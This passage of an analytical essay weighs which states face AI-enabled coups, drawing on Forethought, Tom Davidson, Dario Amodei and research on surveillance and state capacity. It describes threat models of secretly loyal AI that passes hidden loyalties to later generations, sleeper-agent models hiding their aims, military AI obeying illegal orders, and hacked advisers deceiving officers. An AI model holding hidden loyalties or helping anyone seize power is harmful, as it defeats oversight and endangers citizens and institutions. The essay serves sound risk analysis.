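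Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because there would be pressure to make government AI follow the law. But a head of state has legitimate authority and can demand obedience from government systems for ordinary reasons. It is also hard to specify what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch with minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest and the press objects, but the courts let the president go ahead.

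A secretly loyal system would appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. A chief executive who had already replaced most of the company's developers with AI could tell these systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would do the same to the generation after that. The armed forces might eventually buy a compromised system, and few people would have been able to notice the problem.

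Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 such deception was basic and easy to detect, and it took a lot of technical work to produce. Detection methods may also improve. Forethought worries that outside auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were auditing, or would not get to see the model's training data and inner workings.

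Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable systems. One project might pull ahead of its rivals if development costs keep rising, a government merges the projects, or AI starts to speed up AI research. Executives or officials within that project could then reserve the best models for themselves, citing security.

These risk factors are not equally important. In a podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson thought singular loyalty alone would be enough for a head of state to stage a coup, because a president with a loyal robot army would not need a brilliant strategy. He found it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access alone would be enough. Its most obvious use would be to get advice on how to have loyal systems deployed. Otherwise, the plotters would need AI that could design overwhelming weapons and make them quickly in a few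 automated factories. Davidson also expected AI to improve at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

### Routes to a coup

Forethought divides the possible routes into those that use military AI and those in which AI helps with a conventional coup or with backsliding. Military systems might obey a leader's illegal orders because their designers never settled whose orders came first, or because the systems were secretly loyal to the leader. Plotters could also hack them. In one scenario, a president and a few senior officials keep the best cyber tools for themselves. When the legislature opposes the president, he disables some of the army's robots, uses the rest to impose martial law, and disbands the legislature.

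Plotters could also build their own force. In one scenario from the report, a company automates its research and then its factories. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has his robots manufacture an army of tiny drones, which he uses against military and government leaders. This is the most speculative route, since years of technical progress would have to happen within months without anyone stopping the company.

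The plotters might not need to control most of the military systems. Davidson told Filan that 10% could be enough if they were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Similarly, in Singh's account of coups, most officers wait to see who will win, but the military systems might do nothing because they were designed to. A cautious manufacturer might well build robots that stand aside when authority is in dispute, and this would help whoever had robots that would still act.

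Conventional routes to a coup don't require robots. In Forethought's example of a military coup, most officers have come to rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few plotters with privileged cyber tools hack the system and use it to tell every officer who uses it, all at once, that the coup already has the army's support. The hacked system would serve the same purpose as a captured radio station in Singh's account. It could be more effective, because officers know that whoever holds a station chooses what it broadcasts, but they may think their AI adviser is neutral.

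In the corresponding self-coup, a head of state puts all frontier AI development under a government agency. He uses the agency's AI to win landslide elections and prosecute opponents, then carries out a cyber attack on the country's infrastructure and blames a foreign power to justify invoking emergency powers. This resembles the disruption pathway, except that the attacker is already in office.

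AI could also weaken governments' accountability more gradually. Governments that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their citizens. Forethought suggests that taxes on AI companies could have a similar effect. If so, the countries where those companies pay most of their tax would presumably be affected first.

### Which states the argument points to

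On this view, the most exposed state hosts a leading AI project, automates its armed forces and administration early, and relies on one supplier for both. Its political system matters less, because Forethought thinks plotters could use advanced AI to seize power in either a democracy or an autocracy, and an autocrat could use AI systems loyal to him against colleagues who might otherwise remove him.

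These characteristics need not occur together, however. A country with no AI project of its own could buy robot soldiers from abroad and have them obey its president. If Davidson is right that singular loyalty can be enough for a coup, that country would be more exposed than a frontier country that had kept its human soldiers. The report's most direct route to a coup therefore depends on military automation, and building frontier AI matters mainly because it makes early automation more likely. The United States and China, for example, both have the technology and a rival to keep up with.

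Frontier countries do have some dangers of their own. Executives at their AI companies could also plot a coup, a threat with no real equivalent elsewhere, and their governments are in the best position to demand exclusive access to the companies' systems. A government that rents its AI from a foreign company can make demands too, but the company may be able to refuse.

The stakes are also higher in countries building frontier AI. Forethought argues that a successful coup in the leading AI country could allow the coup's leaders to dominate the rest of the world. That is a good reason to give these countries more attention, but it doesn't bear on whether a coup is more likely there.

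### Amodei's ranking

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does rank the possible culprits in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. It assumes AI about as advanced as Forethought does. Such AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with millions of copies running at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei thought it could be only one or two years away, though possibly much further.

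Amodei worries most about actors with a lot of access to AI, a lot of existing political power, or a history of repression. In descending order of concern, he lists the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. China comes first because it has strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance system. Democracies normally have safeguards against using the army and intelligence services on their own citizens. But AI tools need so few people to operate them that a government might get around these safeguards, some of which he thinks are already eroding. AI companies come last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

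This ranking covers threats to freedom in general, including conquest and permanent repression, so it needs some adjustment before it can be applied to coups. The Chinese Communist Party already governs China and would not need a coup to tighten its control. The competitive democracies are the highest-ranked entry for which he describes a domestic seizure of power as the main danger. On that reading, he broadly agrees with Forethought.

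Amodei's remarks on data centres complicate the distinction between countries that build AI and countries that buy it. A large data centre can run frontier AI at scale even in a country that could not have developed it, and the government there could seize the site and use the AI for its own purposes. He considers this a smaller danger than China and thinks data centres pose little risk unless they are very large. He also sees some advantages in building them abroad, but advises caution where the rule of law is less established. Only somebody who already controlled the police or the army could easily seize a data centre, so the danger is mostly of self-coups and repression. The owner might be able to disable the models, or at least withhold newer ones.

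Amodei and callumzc disagree about who the plotters would be. callumzc worries about the smallest group that could cause useful disruption. Amodei argues in a footnote that small groups are the main worry when the aim is destruction, which can be much easier to cause than to prevent. Seizing power, he argues, means overcoming everyone else, so it favours actors who are already strong. The history of coups only partly supports him, because small minorities of an army have often taken power, although they were insiders.

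Amodei has a commercial interest in some of these questions. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In the essay, he also calls for a ban on selling advanced chips to China, where some of Anthropic's competitors are based. His commercial interest doesn't make the ranking wrong, and he does include companies like his own, but he puts them at the bottom, and that choice deserves more scrutiny than the rest of the ranking.

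### Strong institutions

One objection is that the United States, the leading frontier country, has unusually strong protections against a coup. It has old and independent courts, regular elections and a professional army, and no coup there has ever succeeded. Davidson accepts much of this. He told Filan that mature democracies are fairly robust to military coups and that American soldiers are strongly committed to the constitution.

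He replies that democracies have recently looked less robust to leaders who accumulate power from within, and cites Hungary and Venezuela. Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. These cases show that elected leaders can dismantle courts and legislatures without AI. They are weaker evidence about countries that build frontier AI, since neither Hungary nor Venezuela does and American institutions may be harder to capture.

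A more direct reply is that institutions work through people, whom loyal AI could replace. But those institutions would first have to allow the replacement. A legislature would have to fund a robot army, officers would have to write the specifications, courts would hear challenges, and a company would have to agree to the terms. Forethought expects plenty of scrutiny at this stage but thinks that scrutiny might fail in a war or another emergency. Davidson added that the law is uncertain because the US constitution wasn't written with robot armies in mind. He thought a president could make a legal argument for robots that simply follow his orders, though this would go against the constitution's intent.

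Strong institutions could therefore protect a country well if they set conditions before its forces were automated, but much less if they tried to do so afterwards. The objection that strong institutions protect the countries building frontier AI is weaker for China, where courts and the legislature do not check the ruling party, although the party's own leaders have an interest in preventing any one of them from controlling all the military AI.

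### One AI project or several

Another objection is that several companies compete to build frontier AI, so no single one could take over. Forethought agrees that competition helps and says the risk is significantly higher with a single project. Rival projects of similar ability can check each other's systems for secret loyalties, while a project with a large lead would in effect have to audit itself, possibly using AI that was already compromised. Competitors also have a commercial reason to release their best models rather than keep them for a few insiders. If every government system came from one project, the same hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect them all.

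Filan raised the example of arms manufacturers, which have long had fighter planes without trying to seize power. Davidson knew of no such attempt. He said manufacturers would need soldiers to use the weapons, and several manufacturers would have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. He also thought frontier AI could end up with one, two or three leading companies, which would make collusion easier or unnecessary.

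Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no one supplier could stage a coup even if it had compromised every system it supplied. This may not be enough. If 10% of the systems can be enough for a coup, as Davidson suggested, a military with ten equal suppliers would still be vulnerable to any one of them. The other nine suppliers' robots would have to resist the coup rather than stand aside, so someone would have to decide in advance when robots should fight each other over a constitutional question. The suppliers would also have to be independent, because several manufacturers that designed their weapons with the same underlying AI could all pass on the same secret loyalty.

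Competition between AI companies protects a state much better against a disloyal company than against singular loyalty to the state's own leader. If the law requires military robots to obey the president, then robots from five competing companies will all obey the president. One company might refuse the contract, but another could accept it. To guard against the leader, Forethought suggests dividing control within the armed forces, for example by having different officers command separate groups of weapons or by requiring several people to approve an order.

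### If the capabilities spread quickly

If competitors soon caught up, a plotter would lose his exclusive access, and his opponents could use equally good AI to find his hidden plans, counter his propaganda and repair the software he meant to attack. Amodei accepts that such defences could work, but only for people with comparably powerful AI. He worries that whoever leads in AI could pull further ahead, because each generation of AI helps to build the next.

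Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both follow the same path of improvement. If capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same six months make it 64 times as capable. A lead that would be unimportant today could therefore be decisive later, although capability is hard to measure and a 64-fold advantage in research might give a much smaller advantage in politics.

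Spreading AI capabilities rapidly could also move some of the risk from the countries that build AI to those that buy it. If cyber tools spread to everyone, fewer people in the frontier countries would have an exclusive advantage, but many more small groups elsewhere could attempt the disruption pathway. Forethought recommends making most capabilities public but sharing dangerous ones, such as cyber offence, only with trusted groups, which might include auditors and legislators from all major parties.

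Who has access to AI within a country also matters. Amodei points out that several rival powers could each have powerful AI and still repress their own populations, because ordinary people would have nothing comparable. A Chinese model as good as the best American one would not help Congress against a president unless people in Congress could use it. Even then, the model's advice might be of little use if the president already had robots in the streets.

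## The view that AI will change little or protect rulers

The views described so far all expect AI to help people seize power, and they disagree mainly about where. AI could instead make so little difference that mostly the same states remain the most prone to coups. It could also help rulers catch plotters, which would make some of those states safer from coups than they are now.

### Why the list might stay the same

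The strongest predictors in the LSE students' model, military influence in government and a recent coup, have little to do with technology. A junta that buys better software still has soldiers in its cabinet and officers who know that the last coup succeeded.

Coup risk also varies widely between states. Suppose, for illustration, that a state with a recent coup has a 10% chance of another attempt each year, while an established democracy has a 0.1% chance. AI would have to multiply the democracy's risk by a hundred to make the two equal, even if it gave no help to plotters in the other state. A tenfold increase would be serious for the democracy but would still leave its risk at a tenth of the other state's.

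AI may also work badly in the conditions of a coup. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds in orderly institutional settings, which are rare in war, and that uncertainty tends to hinder military automation. A coup in progress is at least as disorderly as war, with a few hours of contradictory reports and commanders guessing at one another's intentions. The article predates much of the recent progress in AI, so its scepticism about the technology is now less convincing than its point about institutions. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), similarly argues that AI's political effects depend heavily on a country's existing institutions and civil society. If so, AI's effect on coup risk would depend mostly on existing differences between states.

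This argument is good for coups in general but weaker for AI-enabled coups. As the example of Chad suggested, AI could make the most difference where conventional plotters have little chance, and a few coups in such places would hardly change the overall list.

Rulers had also become harder to remove before the current generation of AI. Steven Feldstein, who studies digital repression, told the Human Rights Foundation that coups were the most common way for autocrats to lose power from the end of the Second World War until the late 1980s. Democracy Digest reports that the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright found that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 years since. If the chance of falling is constant within each period, it dropped from about 10% a year to about 4%.

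They give digital tools some of the credit. The think tank CNAS (2020), summarising an article on the subject, notes that AI lets regimes track their opponents with far fewer people. But coups began to decline in the 1960s, long before these tools existed, and the three political scientists think the tools mainly counter mass protest. The figures are therefore weak evidence on whether surveillance stops coups.

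### Loyalty and competence

Delegating power is dangerous in an autocracy. A general who can win a war can usually organise a coup too, and his soldiers may prefer him to the ruler. An incompetent general is a smaller threat but loses battles. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. Gunitsky (2026) says in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a post in his newsletter Hegemon, that dictators have usually chosen loyalty, which leaves them with a state that governs badly and cannot handle crises.

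The choice can be put as a simple calculation. Suppose a capable general is worth *G* more to the ruler than a mediocre one, but raises the chance of a successful coup by *d*. If losing power would cost the ruler *L*, he should appoint the capable general only when

*G* > *dL*.

Deposed dictators often end up in exile, in prison or dead, so *L* is large. If *L* is 100 and the capable general adds five percentage points to the risk, his talent must be worth more than 5 for the ruler to gain by promoting him. If surveillance cut the added risk to one point, his talent would only need to be worth more than 1, and the ruler could promote capable people much more often.

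### Watching subordinates or replacing them

In the Foreign Affairs article *The AI Autocrat* (2026), political scientist Seva Gunitsky and security technologist Bruce Schneier argue that AI offers autocrats two ways out of the trade-off. They can use it to watch their subordinates more closely or to replace them. Gunitsky's academic term for both is "agency alignment", via monitoring or via substitution.

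Rulers have long used informers to monitor officials, but informers have their own interests and may lie. Software can detect without their help that a local official has started to spend more or has changed his schedule of meetings.

Substitution removes the official and uses AI instead. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, interrupted the evening news with a sign against the invasion of Ukraine. Margarita Simonyan, who runs RT, another Russian network, has since said that AI generated some of its presenters, and she was pleased that nobody could arrest them. Such presenters also can't protest on air as Ovsyannikova did. Some governments have much larger plans. According to Gunitsky, Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026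 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are only announcements, and a newsreader is much easier to replace than a provincial governor or a tank commander.

### Zero Trust

The best-documented case of monitoring is Zero Trust, an anti-corruption system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with the Communist Party's internal control bodies. According to Stephen Chen's South China Morning Post article *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, the system could cross-check more than 150 protected government databases and map officials' social relationships. It looked for signs such as a jump in bank savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of an official, a relative or a friend. It estimated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a set threshold.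 It could also use satellite images to check whether a village had received a road that the government had paid for.

The system caught 8,721 government employees after 2012, for offences including embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. The experiment covered only 30 counties and cities, mostly poor and remote, because the researchers wanted to avoid large-scale resistance from powerful bureaucrats.

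Even so, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, switched the system off. One researcher said governments there "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". An official at one of the few agencies still using it spoke of enormous pressure, and other officials questioned whether any law allowed a machine to access sensitive databases. Gunitsky dates the start of the rollback to 2019 and thinks the system probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate.

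That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Chen relied largely on unnamed researchers from the project, who had a reason to blame its troubles on its success, and none of the local authorities responded to his questions. The numbers also give no sign that the system found far more corruption than ordinary investigators did. China disciplined an estimated 1.4 million party members and government employees over roughly the same period. Zero Trust covered about 1% of the country's administrative area and accounted for about 0.6% of that total, though the comparison is crude because remote counties may have fewer officials to catch. The system also explained its conclusions poorly, so people had to check them.

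Local officials could obstruct a pilot project, but the central leadership has continued to promote AI for fighting corruption since the rollback. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes new guidelines on using AI to detect bid-rigging, which followed Xi Jinping's call in January 2025 to expand the anti-corruption toolbox. That month, investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator of state assets after AI flagged several tenders. A year later, the party's top anti-corruption body again endorsed AI and big data for supervising officials, according to *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) in the state-run China Daily.

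### From catching thieves to catching plotters

Experience with Zero Trust shows that a regime can monitor its officials by machine, but not that it would detect a coup plot among its military officers. Corruption leaves records because the money has to be moved or kept somewhere, while a colonel can plan a coup in person with people he has known for years and leave no such records.

Plotters are also rare, which makes false alarms a serious problem. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) points out that every predictive system needs a threshold for raising the alarm. A low threshold leads the regime to punish innocent people, which causes a backlash, and a high one misses real threats. If 50 of an army's 100,000 officers were plotting, a system that caught 90% of the plotters and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 45 plotters and about 1,000 innocent officers. Arresting them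 all would give many loyal officers, and their friends, a reason to want the ruler gone.

Fear of repression can also make surveillance data less useful. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which people who fear repression hide what they think, so a more repressive regime has less informative data for training its AI. The paper is about citizens, but officers have at least as much reason to hide their views.

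Even after a correct warning, a ruler still needs somebody to arrest the disloyal commander. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that surveillance alone does not enforce a ruler's orders, because a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey. Under Singh's account, the soldiers ordered to make the arrest will first consider which side is going to win.

Monitoring can still help a ruler without identifying every plotter if it makes officers afraid to approach one another. Rulers who cannot build such systems can buy them. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a trade in surveillance technology that involves China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, as well as countries in Africa and Asia. Plotting could therefore become harder in some coup-prone states, although these tools are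 mostly used to monitor the public.

### Fewer coups, easier self-coups

The claim that AI protects rulers combines two separate conclusions. Coups against rulers may become rarer because AI exposes plots, and self-coups may become easier because, as Abungu and colleagues argued, AI is less likely than people to disobey.

A leader who wants to close the legislature needs people to draft the decrees, block the doors and detain the opposition. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa calls bureaucrats who stall, leak and refuse to cooperate "democracy's quiet sentinels", and warns that autocrats will use AI surveillance to identify and remove them. Software that detects disloyal military officers could also detect civil servants who are about to warn the press.

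The two effects matter in different kinds of state. AI would help an established autocrat mainly by exposing plots, because he has already removed most of the checks that a self-coup would eliminate. In an established democracy, ordinary coups are so rare that exposing plots would help very little, but officials who refuse illegal orders may be an important defence against the president. Democracies already have some of the tools. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study of six systems for surveillance, predictive policing and manipulating information, chosen from both democracies and autocracies.

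Powell and Thyne's coup dataset could miss such a shift because it excludes self-coups. Suppose a state's yearly chance of losing its government to an ordinary coup falls from 2% to 1%, while its chance of a successful self-coup rises from 0.5% to 2%. The total risk rises from about 2.5% to 3%, but the dataset would show the risk of a coup falling by half.

### Dependence on the engineers

Gunitsky and Schneier do not think either remedy frees a ruler from depending on other people. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and the ruler cannot judge their work. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes the general problem that agents with much more expertise than the person they work for become hard to monitor or override. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and came to decide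 who ruled.

Their example is Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led his mercenaries towards Moscow in 2023. Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler may depend on software that sorts intercepted messages and camera feeds, and engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay its alerts by a few hours. Gunitsky sees signs that regimes understand the danger of losing such people. When technology workers began to leave Russia in 2022, the Kremlin subsidised their mortgages and deferred their conscription. It also had economic reasons to do this, so the policy is weak evidence of political fear.

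Most autocracies will have to rent frontier AI from abroad, which changes whose loyalty their rulers depend on. Foreign engineers have no local faction, so they are less likely to join a palace plot, but they work for a company that answers to another government. In June 2026, according to Schneier, the United States barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable model three days after its release, and the company had to shut it off for everyone. A ruler whose police relied on the model would have had no more warning than any other user.

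But engineers would still be a much smaller coalition than an army and a civil service. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post about drone warfare, guesses that the most effective nations will depend on at most a few hundred powerful technology figures and some thousands or tens of thousands of engineers. China's government had more than 50 million people on its payroll in 2016, which is over 500 for each engineer even if there were 100,000 engineers. The guess is not based on data, but it would have to be too low by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

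The reply is convincing for self-coups. A president who needs the cooperation of only thirty engineers can choose them personally and pay them extremely well, which he could never do with every police officer and clerk in the country. Forethought calls this danger singular loyalty.

This argument is less convincing as a reason to think the ruler is safe, because small groups keep secrets better. If each member of a plot has a 5% chance of revealing it, a plot of 100 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while a plot of ten has about a 60% chance. The engineers would still need a new leader whom the country would accept, so they are more likely to decide whether a general's coup succeeds than to take office themselves.

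Whether AI makes a ruler safer depends largely on how much damage one engineer can do unnoticed. If a single administrator can delay every alert in the capital, the ruler has replaced the risk of a large, clumsy plot with the risk of a small, quick one. If every change needs approval from several teams that distrust one another, plotters would have to recruit in all of them, and the ruler would be safer than he was when he relied on his generals. His safety also depends on how long he would need to replace an engineer he had dismissed.

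If AI could maintain itself, a ruler would no longer have to trust engineers, and Gunitsky mentions a prominent researcher who expects this soon. But the ruler would then have to trust systems that neither he nor anyone near him could check. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are as likely as democracies to lose control of autonomous AI, though he reasons from legal theory rather than from cases. The behaviour of rulers who automate early may be better evidence. If they keep paying human informers to watch the engineers, they presumably still see the engineers as a threat.

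## Does state capacity protect a government or arm a plotter?

In a list of four characteristics, callumzc puts state capacity first, reasoning that a weak state has fewer resources to respond to a coordinated attack. But a tax office or camera network that serves a lawful government can also serve whoever replaces it, so a capable state might be harder to seize but more useful to someone who seizes it. The evidence differs between kinds of capacity, and between coups and takeovers by elected leaders.

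### Three kinds of capacity

*Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman 2021) divides state capacity into three parts. Administrative capacity is the ability to make policy, keep records and deliver services. Coercive capacity is the ability to keep order and defend the territory. Fiscal capacity, which the paper calls extractive, is the ability to raise revenue.

All three are hard to measure. Tax revenue as a share of the economy is the obvious measure of fiscal capacity, but a rich country may choose low taxes. The mix of taxes also helps, because a government needs good records to tax incomes, while taxes on trade are much easier to collect.

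Researchers often measure coercive capacity by the number of soldiers or military spending. But a large army can be a sign of insecurity, and some countries keep order with hardly any army. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that surveys thousands of country experts, instead estimates the share of a country's territory that the state effectively controls.

Administrative capacity is the hardest of the three to measure. School enrolment and infant mortality depend partly on wealth and a government's priorities, and experts who rate a bureaucracy may be influenced by how well the country is doing. Some researchers have therefore tried indirect measures. One is the share of people in a census who give an age ending in zero or five, since people round their ages where the state gives them little reason to know the exact number. Another is the share of undeliverable letters that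 a country returns. Researchers sent ten to each of 159 countries, and about 60% came back, after an average of 228 days.

Hanson and Sigman combined 21 indicators into a single index for 1960 to 2015. They treated each indicator *x* as a noisy reading of an underlying capacity *y*:

*x* = *c* + *λy* + *ε*,

where *c* is a constant, *λ* is how strongly the indicator responds to capacity, and *ε* is error. They also tried to estimate two or three underlying capacities, but only the model with one gave stable results. States that are good at taxing tend to be good at administering and keeping order too, so a study that claims to isolate one kind of capacity may be picking up the others.

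The index correlates strongly with expert ratings of bureaucratic quality (0.81), but only weakly with soldiers per head (0.26) and not at all with police officers per head (0.03). It also correlates strongly with the logarithm of income per head (0.79), which makes it hard to separate weak capacity from poverty. The data still ended in 2015 when QoG, a Gothenburg research institute, downloaded them in November 2025, according to its catalogue entry *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, so they predate modern language models.

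A newer index has wider coverage, but it includes the rule of law among its components, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *An index for state capacity* (2022). The rule of law restrains governments as well as helping them to act, so countries that score well on this index will have fewer self-coups partly by definition.

### Coups and takeovers by incumbents

The most relevant study is *Dimensions of State Capacity and Modes of Democratic Breakdown* (2025) by David Andersen, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Svend-Erik Skaaning. It examines which kinds of state capacity are associated with which kinds of democratic breakdown, when a democracy becomes an autocracy. Milan Svolik's 2014 article *Which Democracies Will Last?* had already distinguished breakdowns caused by military coups from those caused by incumbents. Andersen, Knutsen and Skaaning added the distinction between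 administrative and coercive capacity, using a global dataset that goes back to 1789.

*State Institutions at the Forefront of Democratic Resilience* (Kelemen and Knutsen, 2026) measures administrative capacity with four V-Dem indicators: whether the state hires officials on merit, whether they apply the law impartially, how corrupt they are, and whether laws are clear and predictably enforced. It measures coercive capacity by the share of territory under state control and the number of military personnel per head.

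States with high administrative capacity had fewer takeovers by incumbents, and this result held across various versions of the analysis. Administrative capacity did not protect democracies from overthrow by people outside the government, such as military officers. Coercive capacity gave no clear protection against either threat. For coups, this may be because most of them come from the army, which is itself part of that capacity.

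These results do not apply directly to coups as defined here. Recent takeovers by incumbents have mostly been gradual, so the protective effect may apply better to backsliding than to an overnight self-coup. The study also covers only democracies, while most coups have happened outside them. Finally, a failed coup does not end a democracy, so data on when democracies end do not capture it. If capable armies made coup attempts rarer but more likely to succeed, the two effects could cancel out in such data.

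Kelemen and Knutsen describe the effects as statistically significant but don't report their sizes. An earlier study, *State First?* (Andersen and Doucette 2020), does report effect sizes, though for all kinds of democratic breakdown combined. Its data run from 1789 to 2015, and the models with the most controls cover about 4,500 country-years from 104 democracies. Andersen and Doucette compared bureaucratic quality with the share of territory a state controlled. They measured bureaucratic quality on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how rigorously and impartially officials apply the law.

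Democracies that started with better bureaucracies survived longer. In a model that also included territorial control, a full point of bureaucratic quality at the time of the first democratic transition was associated with a yearly risk of breakdown 5.9 percentage points lower. Countries rarely differ by a full point, but a difference of 0.3 would mean about 1.8 percentage points, which is still a lot for a rare event. For example, a democracy with a 3% yearly chance of breaking down has about a 46% chance of doing so within twenty years, compared with about 21% for a democracy with a 1.2% yearly chance. Territorial control also appeared to help at first, but its effect became statistically indistinguishable from zero once the model included income, oil dependence and bureaucratic quality.

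Andersen and Doucette also looked at changes within countries. A fall of 0.1 in bureaucratic quality since the first transition to democracy was associated with a risk of breakdown about 1.8 percentage points higher the following year. This result is harder to interpret, because a leader who plans to dismantle democracy may start by filling the civil service with supporters. The decline would then be an early stage of the takeover rather than its cause. The comparison of starting levels avoids this problem because it uses the quality of each country's bureaucracy when democracy first arrived. Andersen and Doucette found similar results when they used terrain and old land inheritance rules to isolate variation that later politics could not have caused.

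They suggest that impartial officials lower the stakes of elections. Where the winning party hands out jobs, pensions and school places, defeat does more harm to the losing side, so both sides have more reason to break the rules. They expected impartial officials to discourage both military coups and takeovers by incumbents, but the later study supports them only on takeovers by incumbents.

The ranking of administration above territorial control may also depend on how researchers divide up the state, because the different capacities are closely correlated. In his dissertation, *Stateness and Democratic Stability*, Andersen distinguished the monopoly on violence, administrative effectiveness and agreement on citizenship, and argued that the state's importance for democratic stability depends on which of the three is studied.

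Neither study tests fiscal capacity, but Slater, Smith and Nair (2014), in *Economic Origins of Democratic Breakdown?*, provide some evidence on it. In data from 139 countries between 1972 and 2007, they found that coups and democratic breakdown were less common where taxes redistributed more. This counts against the theory they were testing, that rich elites overthrow democracies to stop them redistributing wealth. They also found no sign in Southeast Asia's history that successful redistribution had provoked seizures of power, or that the new rulers had reversed it. They conclude that postcolonial democracies break down because their states are weak.

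The correlation alone does not establish that conclusion. A country that has avoided coups for decades has had time to build a tax system, and richer countries find it easier to tax incomes. Revenue could still plausibly help prevent coups, since a government with a reliable income can pay its soldiers. Slater and colleagues do not necessarily contradict the later finding that capacity fails to prevent coups, because they study a different part of the state over a much shorter period.

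### Responding to a coordinated attack

None of these studies tests callumzc's claim about coordinated attacks. The closest evidence is *Economic Crisis, Bureaucratic Quality and Democratic Breakdown*, by Andersen and Suthan Krishnarajan, which covers democracies from 1903 to 2010 and finds that a good bureaucracy weakens the link between economic crisis and democratic breakdown. This gives some support to the general idea that capable states withstand shocks. But an economic crisis lasts for months or years, which gives officials time to distribute aid and revise budgets, while a coup is often over within a day.

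The number of engineers a state employs may matter little on that timescale. In Singh's account, officers wait to see who is winning, so the government mainly needs to reach its commanders and convince them that it is still in charge. A poor state could do that with a loyal presidential guard and a few satellite phones, while a very capable one could fail if its commanders were undecided. This is consistent with the finding that coercive capacity does not protect democracies from coups, although that finding hardly proves it.

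Weak states also tend to have less digital infrastructure to attack. Hanson and Sigman found that, at a given level of income, one extra point on their index of state capacity was associated with a score 0.11 higher on the United Nations index of electronic government, which runs from 0 to 1. The first two items on callumzc's list therefore tend not to occur together.

Suppose a capable state runs 80% of its essential services on digital systems and has a 20% chance of failing to contain an attack, while a weak state runs 10% of its services this way and has an 80% chance of failing. The expected loss is 16% of services in the capable state and 8% in the weak one. Other numbers would reverse the result, so capacity alone does not determine which state is more vulnerable to disruption. Weak capacity is clearly worse only when the two states are equally digital.

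Weak states also fall less often than one might expect. Bunce, Pepinsky and colleagues write in *State Capacity and Accountability in Low-Income States* (2025) that very imperfect regimes have most often survived contests between incumbents and oppositions in Africa and other low-income regions. One likely reason is that weakness limits incumbents too. A president whose officials barely reach the provinces will find it hard to rig elections there or shut down every opposition group.

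### What a capable state gives the person who takes it

The opposite claim is that capacity arms the plotter. Somebody who seizes a capable state gets registers of who lives where, a payroll system that can reward loyal soldiers, and a police force that can find opponents. Luttwak's third precondition, that a state must have a political centre worth seizing, partly implies this. Hanson (2018) discusses a related question, whether capacity helps an authoritarian government stay in power if it holds elections. He sees several ways it might, but says good indicators for testing them are badly lacking.

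Capacity helps a usurper only if the people who run the state cooperate. In March 1920, during the Kapp Putsch, troops occupied Berlin and installed a new chancellor, Wolfgang Kapp. Germany had one of the most capable bureaucracies in the world, but senior civil servants refused to work for him and the central bank refused to give him money. A general strike shut down much of the rest of the country, and Kapp gave up within a week. The strike may well have mattered more than the civil servants' refusal, but occupying the ministries did not give Kapp the use of the German state.

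Digital systems could reduce this dependence on cooperation, and governments have already used ordinary administrative systems for political purposes. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), the study mentioned earlier, selected six systems from different kinds of regime. Each had to credibly use AI, carry out surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and have enough public information available in English.

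| System | Place of use | Regime, as classed in the study | Purpose | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Liberal democracy | Reading number plates | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | Identifying suspects | Expanding |
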